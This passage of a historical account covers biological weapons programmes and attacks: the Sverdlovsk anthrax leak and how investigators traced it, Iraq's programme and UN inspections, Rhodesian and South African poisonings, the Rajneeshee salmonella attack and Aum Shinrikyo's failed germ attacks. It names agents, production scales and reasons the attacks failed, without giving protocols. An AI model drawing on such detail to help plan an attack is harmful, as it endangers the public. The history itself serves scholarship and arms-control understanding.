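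Meselson and several American colleagues left those meetings thinking that the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case that needed more evidence. That year a scientists' newsletter published his article, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, beside an appeal for the next American administration to review its accusations and for both countries to open their defensive laboratories to each other's scientists. The experts who accepted the Soviet account had relied on doctors who were there during the outbreak, but could not check hospital records or speak to families.

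### How investigators traced the source

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The team included Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated victims in intensive care and had been one of the Soviet doctors at the Moscow talks. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct them. It obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families, and compared it with names on graves, hospital lists and pathologists' notes. The team left out three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man whom a pathologist had examined, which gave 66 deaths. It also identified 11 survivors. The team held no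 interviews inside Compound 19, so 66 is best treated as a minimum.

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team asked where each patient had lived and worked and what they had been doing before they became ill. Of the patients whose home and workplace were known, all but nine had lived or worked in the south of the city. Five of these nine had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, according to one family's diary, and the men went home every evening. If they caught anthrax there, they caught it during the day that week.

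The investigators then mapped where 66 patients, including survivors, had probably spent their days that week. They placed most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. Fifty-seven fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that could have taken them there: a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker. Tainted meat would not easily explain why the patients' locations on working days were concentrated in this strip.

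Veterinary documents recorded anthrax in livestock in six villages south of the city, the farthest 50 kilometres away. All six lay on an extension of the line of human cases. In Abramovo, where the first two sheep died on 5 April, the team interviewed the owners of six of the dead sheep. Some of the livestock documents came from Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister during the outbreak, who had helped to write the Soviet case for tainted meat.

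Finally, the investigators checked the city airport's three-hourly wind reports for times when the wind had blown along the strip. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness, it did so only on Monday 2 April, for most of the day. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the reports showed a wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on that Monday and drifted south.

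Some evidence did not fully fit a leak. Soviet papers mentioned a sheep slaughtered in one village on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, which could suggest that animals caught the disease before people did. But the earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April. One Russian official argued that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound. The investigators answered that a cloud spreads out as it travels, becoming thinner but reaching more people. They also did not know exactly where people inside the two compounds had been.

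The outbreak's long duration was compatible with a single leak, although it had seemed to favour the official story of contaminated meat. If everyone who died had breathed in anthrax on 2 April, the slowest case took 43 days to appear. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that anthrax can remain dormant in the lungs for weeks. The team could not explain why no victim was younger than 24. Older people may be more susceptible, or few young people may have been in the path of the cloud. Families that shared contaminated meat should have had sick children too, so the absence of young victims does not support the official story.

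### Evidence from the victims' bodies

The map showed where the disease had come from, and autopsies gave independent evidence of how it had entered the body. The pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg had carried them out in 1979 and preserved notes and tissue. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993) reported that all 42 bodies had the damage to the lymph nodes and tissues of the chest that inhaled anthrax causes, and that they and their colleagues had grown anthrax bacteria from 20 of them. The official account had attributed every death to intestinal anthrax. Meselson's *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993) reported the result to readers in the defence field more than a year before his own team published its map.

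Researchers tested DNA from the preserved tissue to identify what had escaped. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998) reported at least four of the five categories of anthrax strain then known. Each strain belongs to only one category, so the samples appeared to contain at least four strains, which would be unlikely in a natural outbreak. Later results pointed to one main strain, which *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* places in a group found across Europe and Asia.

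Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed the anthrax genome from the tissue of two victims. It closely resembled a Russian vaccine strain and showed no sign of genetic engineering or of a mixture of strains. This does not refute the 1998 finding of a mixture, because the earlier tests had not found one in those two samples either.

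The genome could not show the purpose of the work. The strain's resemblance to a vaccine strain does not settle whether officials at the compound were developing a better vaccine, as they had said, because a weapons plant could also use an ordinary natural strain, and the Soviet stocks of the time consisted of such strains. The case for a breach of the Convention depends on other evidence, chiefly Zilinskas's account of the institute. He writes that its main task was mass production for weapons, and that the production plant closed soon after the accident and its work moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

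Meselson's team did not establish what caused the release. Sahl and colleagues repeat an explanation from local sources that someone compromised the safety filters on the plant's air system during routine maintenance. No official report has confirmed it.

### Defectors and Yeltsin's admission

The Sverdlovsk leak gave Western governments reason to suspect a weapons programme, but they learned its size from a defector. In 1989 Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main research institutes, went to the British embassy in Paris while visiting France and asked for asylum. Leitenberg dates this to October and Zilinskas to March. British officials flew him to England and questioned him for several years. His name became public only in 1994. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

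In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied to President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and Secretary of State James Baker that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew of it. Officials had begun discussing it in November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems", and had proposed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. Gorbachev approved a gradual reduction in 1987. Leitenberg points out that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, and that by 1990 he was losing control of the country, which may explain why he did not close the programme.

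A second important defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, left in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He had been a senior manager at Biopreparat and became its best-known witness. His account is strongest where he describes his own work. He has also suggested that the Red Army spread tularaemia, a disease carried by rodents, among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942, before he was born. This claim remains uncorroborated. Erhard Geissler and other historians dispute it because the disease was already common among civilians there, infected rodents were widespread, and neither army's records mention an attack.

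Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president after the Soviet collapse, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In April 1992 he acknowledged that the programme had violated the Convention for about twenty years, and ordered its closure. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee soon cast doubt on the statement. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin left in place the officers he had promised to dismiss, and that Britain and the United States believed the programme was still running in September 1992.

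Western money and scientific cooperation gradually opened the civilian sites to foreigners. Biopreparat's institutes closed or switched to medical work, more than half of its scientists left, and the Stepnogorsk factory was demolished. The anti-plague institutes outside Russia also opened to foreigners, except in Turkmenistan, but those inside Russia stayed closed. Leitenberg found that almost nothing from the programme appears to have reached other countries.

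Russia never opened the Defence Ministry's three main institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, to foreign inspectors, although it had agreed in 1992 to allow visits. After Vladimir Putin came to power, the Russian government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and returned to the claim that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

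## Iraq's programme, and the smaller ones of Rhodesia and South Africa

Iraq, unlike Russia, had to open its military sites to foreign inspectors after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. United Nations teams worked there for more than seven years, and American-led investigators searched the country again after the invasion of 2003. As a result, historians know Iraq's biological weapons programme in unusual detail. They know much less about the programmes of Rhodesia and South Africa, whose white minority governments used poisons, and perhaps diseases, against their opponents.

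### Iraq's programme to 1991

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until after the Gulf War. Its intelligence services began work on biological weapons in the 1970s at Salman Pak, near Baghdad. The main account of what followed is *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a summary by UNMOVIC, the second of two United Nations inspection bodies. It records that in 1978 the government closed the institute in charge, citing poor results. Some research continued under the security services, including work on a wheat disease that might damage an enemy's economy.

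The army became interested in biological weapons during the war with Iran (1980–1988). Iraq was already using chemical weapons against Iranian troops, and in 1983 the head of the chemical programme suggested biological ones. In 1985 a small group began studying anthrax and botulinum toxin at the main chemical weapons site. In 1987 the group moved to Salman Pak, where it came under Hussein Kamel, the head of the security services and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

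In 1988 Iraq built a production plant at Al Hakam, in the desert west of Baghdad, in about nine months. Foreign contractors had worked on Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose, so Iraq kept them away from Al Hakam. Secrecy made equipment harder to obtain. Foreign suppliers could not get export licences for the large equipment Iraq wanted, so Iraq took equipment from civilian sites instead.

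After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq increased production, took over an animal vaccine factory and an agricultural research centre, and began filling weapons. It later declared 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads, filled with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, a mould poison best known for causing liver cancer. Some histories put the number of bombs at 166. Both totals come from Iraq's own statements, and American investigators later judged the evidence for the original number uncertain.

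Coalition aircraft bombed only one of the programme's five main sites, Salman Pak. Al Hakam escaped bombing because nobody outside Iraq knew what it was. The aircraft also bombed a baby-milk factory that inspectors never connected with the programme.

### Why Iraq did not use the weapons

Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities during the war, none of them with a chemical or biological warhead. Many Americans and Israelis believed their governments' threats had deterred Iraq from using such weapons. On 9 January 1991 President George Bush wrote to Saddam that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used them. His Secretary of State, James Baker, told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States would then remove the Iraqi government. Baker also meant to suggest that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, although Bush had privately ruled this out in December.

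Iraqi officials later said that the warning had worked. In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives three reasons to doubt them. Saddam could win sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. He could also tell his commanders that he had spared the Iraqi people, instead of admitting that he feared for his position. Finally, Bush's letter had threatened the same response to terrorism and to the destruction of Kuwait's oil wells, yet Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the wells.

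Recordings and papers that American forces captured from Saddam's government in 2003 further weaken the simpler explanations. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises a talk by the researcher David Palkki, who had studied them. Saddam thought that the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not he used his unconventional weapons, and had rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. He had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him, so he learned little from Baker's threat. Palkki concluded that several factors together deterred Iraq.

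Another possibility is that Saddam doubted the weapons would work, but there is no sign that he thought them useless. In November 1990 he boasted to advisers that hardly any country could match Iraq's chemical and germ weapons, and in January 1991 Kamel told him that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Kamel may have exaggerated, because Saddam's advisers had learned not to bring him bad news. There were good reasons for doubt, since Iraq had adapted its biological bombs from chemical ones and UNMOVIC considered them inefficient for spreading disease.

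The recordings best support the view that Iraq planned to keep the weapons for a last reprisal. In *Biological Warfare* (2004), the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for Iraq's weapons in 2003, describes a leadership meeting just before the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam authorised the use of biological weapons against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces, and wanted to strike every Israeli city. The conditions for using them were not fully spelled out, but the group inferred that Saddam would do so if the leadership itself was threatened or the United States used unconventional weapons. The plan resembled his public threat in April 1990 to "burn half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, reported in The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*.

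The coalition freed Kuwait and stopped well short of Baghdad, so neither condition was met. In *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, Golov (2013) reaches the same conclusion about the missiles fired at Israel and argues that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minor part. He warns that the records are incomplete, because Saddam told his staff not to write down secret projects and appointed a committee to erase papers on these weapons.

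Deterrence may still explain why Saddam set such strict conditions, since a leader who expected no retaliation would have had less reason to wait until his government was about to fall. In captivity in 2004, Saddam gave a different explanation. "Do you think we are mad?" he asked an American interviewer, and said that using such weapons would have discredited Iraq's supporters. But he was a prisoner facing trial and had reason to say so, and his orders of January 1991 are better evidence of what he was prepared to do.

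### How the inspectors uncovered the programme

In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles under the supervision of a new inspection body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq replied that it had no biological weapons. Before the first biological inspectors arrived, Iraqi staff removed records, decontaminated buildings and prepared cover stories.

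The inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction. The presidential adviser Amir al-Sa'adi later compared the harm this decision did to Iraq with the harm done by invading Kuwait.

In August Iraq admitted to military research at Salman Pak, but not to producing weapons. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam the following month. Iraq said the plant would make vaccines or animal feed, but it stood alone in the desert with bunkers and anti-aircraft guns, and the economic case for it was weak. The inspectors were suspicious, but samples from the equipment tested negative. They also thought that nobody would handle dangerous germs in a building with so few safety precautions, but the Iraqis had accepted more risk than the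 inspectors would have.

The inspectors saw other evidence but did not recognise it. In October 1991 UNSCOM's chemical team supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. The next year inspectors examined fragments of biological bombs and warheads, which Iraq passed off as chemical. Foreign governments gave the inspectors intelligence about many suspicious sites, but none of those they visited as a result turned out to belong to the programme. The governments had not named Al Hakam, the vaccine factory or the agricultural centre.

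The breakthrough came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth media before 1991. Laboratories use these nutrients to grow bacteria, and hospitals need only small amounts to diagnose infections. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* introduces a memoir by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who ran the biological monitoring from 1995 to 1998. Her team found 22 tonnes unused. Iraq said that hospitals had consumed the other 20, but the types and quantities did not suit hospital work and suggested production on an industrial scale.

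In December 1994 the inspectors asked several governments about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel supplied documents on ten tons of growth media that a British company had sold in the 1980s, according to JTA, the Jewish news agency. The media were an ordinary commercial product, and only the quantity was suspicious.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan on 8 August, apparently because of a feud with Saddam's son Uday. Iraq then blamed him for the concealment and withdrew its latest declaration. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq admitted filling weapons with the agents and handed over many documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

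Iraq admitted producing biological agents more than five weeks before Kamel defected, though he often gets the credit for exposing the programme. Inspectors had already established the production from missing growth media. His defection frightened the government into admitting to the biological bombs and warheads, which the inspectors suspected but could not prove. He told UN officials in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 on the promise of a pardon, and relatives killed him within days.

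Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision that year. Inspectors found anthrax spores at its dump sites and traces of anthrax DNA on warhead fragments, which supported the new account. They could not confirm the quantities, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) told the Security Council that Iraq had misled the inspectors for their first four years and that they could not verify its claim to have disarmed. It also reported physical evidence that Iraq had kept some biological warheads after the date it claimed to have destroyed them all.

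### The false intelligence of 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, arguing that it still had weapons of mass destruction. American intelligence agencies had stated in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq possessed biological weapons and mobile factories for making more. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an official American inquiry, found that the estimate's main conclusions on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "were all wrong".

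Almost all the information on mobile factories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence passed on his reports without checking him properly, and analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency trusted them because they matched what the analysts already believed. Some intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but nobody told Powell about them.

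The Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons and no mobile factories. Two captured trailers that officials had suspected of being factories were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though up to 25 bombs might remain undiscovered, their contents long since degraded. It thought Saddam had hoped to revive the programme until late 1995, when he abandoned it because its discovery might prolong the economic sanctions. He still wanted other weapons of mass destruction once sanctions ended, but the group found no sign that Iraq's leaders were interested in biological ones after the mid-1990s.

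The search did find things that Iraq had hidden. An official had kept a few cultures from the old programme. The intelligence service had run laboratories in Baghdad that the inspectors never knew about, and a small team there had killed people by testing poisons on them, apparently to develop means of assassination. The tests seem to have continued until the mid-1990s. The group found no evidence linking the tests to military weapons.

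Saddam contributed to the mistake. According to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), another volume of the Survey Group's findings, he had let his generals think he had weapons of mass destruction in reserve, and their morale fell sharply when he told them in December 2002 that there were none. He believed that his chemical and biological weapons had stopped the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991, which gave him a reason not to look defenceless.

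The WMD Commission accepted that Iraq's record gave analysts reason for suspicion, but blamed them for turning that suspicion into a presumption that no evidence could overturn. Iraq had embarrassed the intelligence agencies by hiding its weapons successfully before the Gulf War, and analysts afterwards read contrary evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding its weapons better. The commission found no sign that political pressure had altered their judgements, but its mandate did not cover how politicians had used those judgements.

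UNSCOM put the burden of proof on Iraq. Only Iraq knew what it had made, so it was fair to require a full account before lifting sanctions. An incomplete account justified continued inspection, but it did not show that the missing weapons existed. Iraq could never have completed the account, because Saddam had destroyed weapons without recording it. In February 2003 Iraqi workers were still digging up bomb fragments to prove the destruction. Inspectors had verified 128 of the 157 bombs by the time they left in March.

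Outsiders underestimated Iraq's programme before 1995, because a vaccine factory it used looked like an ordinary one, and overestimated it by 2002, because they had learned not to trust appearances. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter in a study of efforts to stop the spread of weapons, says Iraq was successfully disarmed but the governments applying the pressure never recognised this. Inspectors in Iraq judged the programme better than distant analysts did. Kraatz-Wadsack argues that the monitoring from 1995 to 1998 deterred Iraq from starting again, and nobody has found evidence of banned biological work at the sites her teams watched.

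### Rhodesia

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, fought African nationalist guerrillas from the 1960s until 1979, and in the later 1970s its police intelligence branch began to poison them. The fullest history is *Dirty War* (2017) by the American researcher Glenn Cross, who interviewed dozens of former Rhodesian officers and used the few surviving papers. A handful of scientists and students poisoned clothing, food and medicine, which intermediaries passed to guerrillas and their recruits. Cross found that for months at a time these poisons caused more casualties than conventional weapons. Most of the poisons were chemicals, however, so the best-documented killings count as chemical rather than biological warfare.

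The evidence for the use of disease is weaker. Former members of the security forces have described putting cholera bacteria into water supplies, but there is no reliable count of any people who fell ill as a result.

The most serious allegation concerns an anthrax epidemic that began in 1978 and infected thousands of people, most of whom caught the treatable skin form from cattle. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists it as intentional, with at least 82 deaths. The usual figure is 182 deaths among more than 10,000 cases. The American doctor Meryl Nass argued in 1992 that the epidemic's size and its spread into new areas looked suspicious. Cross thought a natural cause more likely. Anthrax already occurred in the country's cattle, and the war had disrupted the vaccination and veterinary controls that kept it in check. No document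 or participant's confession supports the allegation, which remains unproven.

### South Africa's Project Coast

The South African army began Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological programme, in 1981. South Africa had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran Project Coast through front companies, including a biological laboratory near Pretoria. Officials justified the project as protection against chemical weapons that South African troops might face in Angola.

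The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, held hearings on the project in 1998. Scientists testified about making poisons for assassins, and the commission obtained a laboratory list from 1989 that included contaminated food, drink and cigarettes. The testimony and the list are strong evidence of preparations for murder, but they seldom show who received an item or whether it killed anyone. Witnesses also described research on a vaccine to make black people infertile, which the laboratory never produced.

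The evidence for actual biological attacks is weaker. A former member of a covert army unit said the unit had put cholera into the water of a Namibian refugee camp in 1989, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Manheim and Lewis list an intentional use of cholera in South Africa in the late 1970s, with unclear results. If that date is right, it was not part of Project Coast, which did not yet exist.

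Prosecutors charged Basson with murder, conspiracy, fraud and drug offences. A judge acquitted him in 2002 after a trial of two and a half years. The judge had refused to hear some of the charges about killings outside South Africa. The acquittal concerned particular crimes, not whether the programme existed. In 2013 the country's medical council found him guilty of unprofessional conduct.

Neither Rhodesia nor South Africa is known to have caused mass casualties with disease, mainly, it seems, because neither was trying to. Both wanted to kill particular enemies without being caught, and a poisoned shirt or bottle was easier to target at individuals and to deny than an epidemic. Their laboratories were also small, and there is no known evidence that either country filled bombs or shells with disease agents as Iraq did.

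## Two sects that tried biological attack: the Rajneeshees and Aum Shinrikyo

Two religious movements, the Rajneeshees in Oregon and Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, tried biological attack for their own purposes, unlike the poisoners of Rhodesia and South Africa, who worked for governments. In both cases an election was part of the reason. The Rajneeshees gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984. Aum Shinrikyo was much richer and wanted to kill on a vast scale, but in five years of trying it apparently made nobody ill with a germ or a toxin, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

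### The salad bars of The Dalles

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, and began building a city there. Neighbours and county officials opposed them in court and at planning hearings. Two of the three seats on the county's governing board were up for election in November 1984, and the commune's leaders, under Rajneesh's secretary Ma Anand Sheela, set out to win them. They brought in thousands of homeless people from around the country to vote. They also planned to make other voters too ill to go to the polls.

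In August two county commissioners fell ill after drinking water the commune gave them during a visit, and one needed hospital treatment. In September members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in The Dalles, the county seat, as a rehearsal for election day. In *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, Török, Tauxe and colleagues counted 751 cases between 9 September and 10 October in a town of about 10,000 people. At least 45 people went to hospital, and nobody died.

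Health officials soon established that most of the patients had eaten from salad bars. Eight of the ten affected restaurants had one, compared with three of the town's 28 other restaurants. But the suspect foods differed between restaurants, and the officials found no ingredient, supplier or water source that all ten shared. Many restaurant workers were ill too, and sick workers often contaminate food, so a preliminary report blamed the food handlers' hygiene.

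In hindsight, it seems unlikely that carelessness alone led workers at ten restaurants to start the same outbreak within a few weeks. The officials considered sabotage, but nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand, and they knew of no earlier case like it. Many residents suspected the commune. In February 1985 a local congressman, James Weaver, accused its members in a speech to the House of Representatives, but he had only circumstantial evidence.

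The commune's role in the poisoning came to light because its leaders quarrelled. In September 1985 Sheela and several aides left for Europe, and Rajneesh told reporters that they had committed the poisoning and other crimes. Investigators then searched the commune's medical laboratory and found salmonella indistinguishable from the outbreak strain, and a member confessed. Sheela and Ma Anand Puja, the nurse who ran the laboratory, pleaded guilty in 1986 and served less than three years in prison. Török and colleagues did not publish their study until 1997, partly because officials feared it would encourage imitators.

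The plan to win the election failed. Officials began checking whether the newcomers were entitled to vote, and the commune gave up the contest and did not repeat the poisoning in November. The attack caused about three-quarters of the known casualties from biological agents in private hands in the twentieth century. Kortepeter and Parker (1999), in *Potential biological weapons threats*, cite a count by Carus of 990 casualties and ten deaths. The Rajneeshees had wanted the outbreak to look natural, and it passed as natural for a year.

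### Aum's beliefs, money and recruits

Much of the evidence on Aum Shinrikyo's weapons comes from men who had been sentenced to death. Richard Danzig, a former United States Secretary of the Navy, began visiting them in prison in 2008. He told VICE that people had been debating whether terrorists could build weapons of mass destruction as if no group had ever tried. His team's study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), was followed by a revised Japanese edition, *オウム真理教* (2012). The interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities did not allow recordings. Endo Seiichi, who had run the biological work, refused to take part.

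The police investigation had left large gaps for the interviews to fill because detectives had concentrated on the nerve gas attacks. Japan's Ministry of Justice also records that prosecutors limited the charges against the group's leader, Asahara Shoko, to speed up his trial.

Asahara was a nearly blind acupuncturist and seller of herbal medicines who opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He soon claimed to be a saviour and predicted that the world was about to end. At first he taught that 30,000 monks and nuns could prevent the catastrophe through spiritual practice. By 1988 he was promising to save only his followers, and later he decided to hasten the end. He also taught that an enlightened person could kill someone to rescue that person's soul from bad karma. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. This slightly overstates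 the aim, since Asahara expected his followers to survive.

Aum Shinrikyo grew from about 1,300 members in 1987 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Monks and nuns gave it everything they owned, and some new members paid thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* cites a US Senate inquiry that put the group's resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion, although another estimate gives a range starting at $300 million.

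Asahara recruited at universities, and several of his senior followers had scientific training. Endo had been doing graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University. Tsuchiya Masami had a master's degree in chemistry, Nakagawa Tomomasa was a doctor, and Murai Hideo had studied astrophysics before working for a steel company. Many of the inner circle loved science fiction, and they wanted to build earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. They also bought land in Australia where they hoped to mine uranium.

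Aum Shinrikyo had committed murder before it began to make biological weapons. When a member drowned accidentally during a ritual in 1988, the leaders burned his body in secret to avoid bad publicity. A friend of the dead man, Taguchi Shuji, saw what had happened and later wanted to leave, so Asahara had him strangled. In November 1989 six members killed Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

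Aum then put up 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990 and spent about $7 million. None of them won. Asahara himself received 1,783 of some 500,000 votes, and he concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving.

### Five years of failed attacks

After the election Asahara ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin. They wanted to punish the voters, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Between March and July 1990 they made 20 to 40 releases in and around Tokyo, at targets including the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

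Meanwhile Asahara had summoned his followers to the southern island of Ishigaki to escape a disaster he said was coming. It did not happen, but about 1,000 people came and many became monks or nuns, so the failed attack did the movement no harm.

Danzig and colleagues calculated from Nakagawa's recollections that Aum made about 450 tonnes of liquid for these attacks. Bleek doubts this figure, but making even a much smaller quantity would have taken considerable effort, and the product did not work.

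In 1992 the group turned to anthrax. The next summer it released material from the roof of its building in Kameido, a crowded district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets apparently died, though nobody established why. It then made perhaps 10 to 20 more releases from trucks in July and August. There is no evidence that any of the releases infected anyone. Doctors reported only four human cases of anthrax in Japan in the 1990s. One was a man in a neighbouring ward, but he fell ill more than a year later and had no apparent connection with the release.

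A laboratory study years later explained why the Kameido release had been harmless. Scientists grew 48 colonies of anthrax bacteria from a sample officials had collected in 1993, and all 48 had the same genetic profile as a strain that Japanese vets use to vaccinate animals. The geneticist Paul Keim, who had worked on the identification, re-examined the bacteria for Danzig's team in 2010 and confirmed the match.

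It is less clear why the group used a vaccine strain. Some analysts have suggested that it was a mistake, a rehearsal or sabotage by a member. Nakagawa and Joyu Fumihiro, the group's spokesman, told the interviewers that the leaders knew it was a vaccine strain but believed Endo had made it deadly by "genetic engineering". If Endo tried, the bacteria from Kameido show that he failed, and Bleek thinks the task was almost certainly beyond the group.

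Aum also went back to botulinum toxin. Members tried to kill Ikeda Daisaku, the leader of a rival religious movement, in November 1993, and a lawyer who opposed them a year later. On 15 March 1995 they left three cases intended to release the toxin at Kasumigaseki underground station in central Tokyo. All these attempts failed.

### The turn to nerve gas

Tsuchiya made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin in the summer of 1993, and by August Asahara had begun to favour chemical weapons. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were due to rule on a dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 200 were injured.

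By March 1995, Aum's leaders knew that the police were preparing to raid its premises. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on underground trains that ran through the government district. Thirteen people died. Estimates of the number injured usually range from 5,000 to more than 6,000, but the higher figures mostly count people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think that a few hundred suffered serious physical injury. The group had made this sarin in a hurry, and it was much weaker than the batch used in Matsumoto.

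### How the group defeated itself

Aum's organisation made failures hard to notice and dangerous to admit. Danzig and colleagues found that a small inner circle did most of the sensitive work. Lower-ranking members helped in the buildings, probably often without knowing what the work was for. This kept the programme secret but also kept out people with useful skills. The same few leaders had to handle the group's lawsuits and quarrels with neighbours, which took them away from the weapons work for weeks at a time.

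Asahara isolated or killed people who objected, and followers who would not object to a murder were unlikely to tell him that his weapons did not work. When Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the murder of the Sakamoto family, Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told the interviewers that this had built up his trust in Asahara. Another senior member, Ouchi Toshihiro, testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime, and that each of them assumed someone else would speak up if it was wrong.

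Rank in Aum depended on religious devotion and decided who received money and help. Endo ran the work on bacteria, although he had trained on viruses and had abandoned his studies to join the group. Tsuchiya, a more capable scientist, was his subordinate. Danzig and colleagues suspect that Endo kept promoting biological weapons partly to protect his standing against Tsuchiya. This would explain why the group attacked Ikeda with botulinum toxin and sarin on the same day.

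Before an attack on Ikeda the following month, a junior member did give a warning. Murai had ordered a truck for releasing sarin, and the man building it told him it would catch fire. Murai overruled him. The truck caught fire during the attack, and one of the attackers, Niimi Tomomitsu, was so badly poisoned that he needed an antidote to survive.

The group also went into mass production without good evidence that its biological agents worked. Nakagawa tested the 1990 product on 2,000 to 3,000 mice and saw no toxic effect, but some mice died, so he considered the result ambiguous. One member nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid and did not fall ill. Nakagawa and another leader later accidentally inhaled some of the anthrax, and when they stayed healthy they suspected it was harmless. After each failure the leaders blamed the equipment or the wind, and Endo kept insisting that a faulty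 sprayer had killed his anthrax. Asahara finally decided that American warnings about germ terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

These habits cannot be the whole explanation, because the same secretive and fearful organisation made sarin. Tsuchiya's ability was one difference. Danzig suggested another when he presented the study. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel".

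The organisation's weaknesses did damage the chemical programme when it tried to expand. Aum built a factory to produce 70 tonnes of sarin, at a cost the United Nations later put at $30 million, but the factory never worked. Nakagawa blamed Murai and the factory's other manager, who he said did not know how to run such a large project.

### What the police missed

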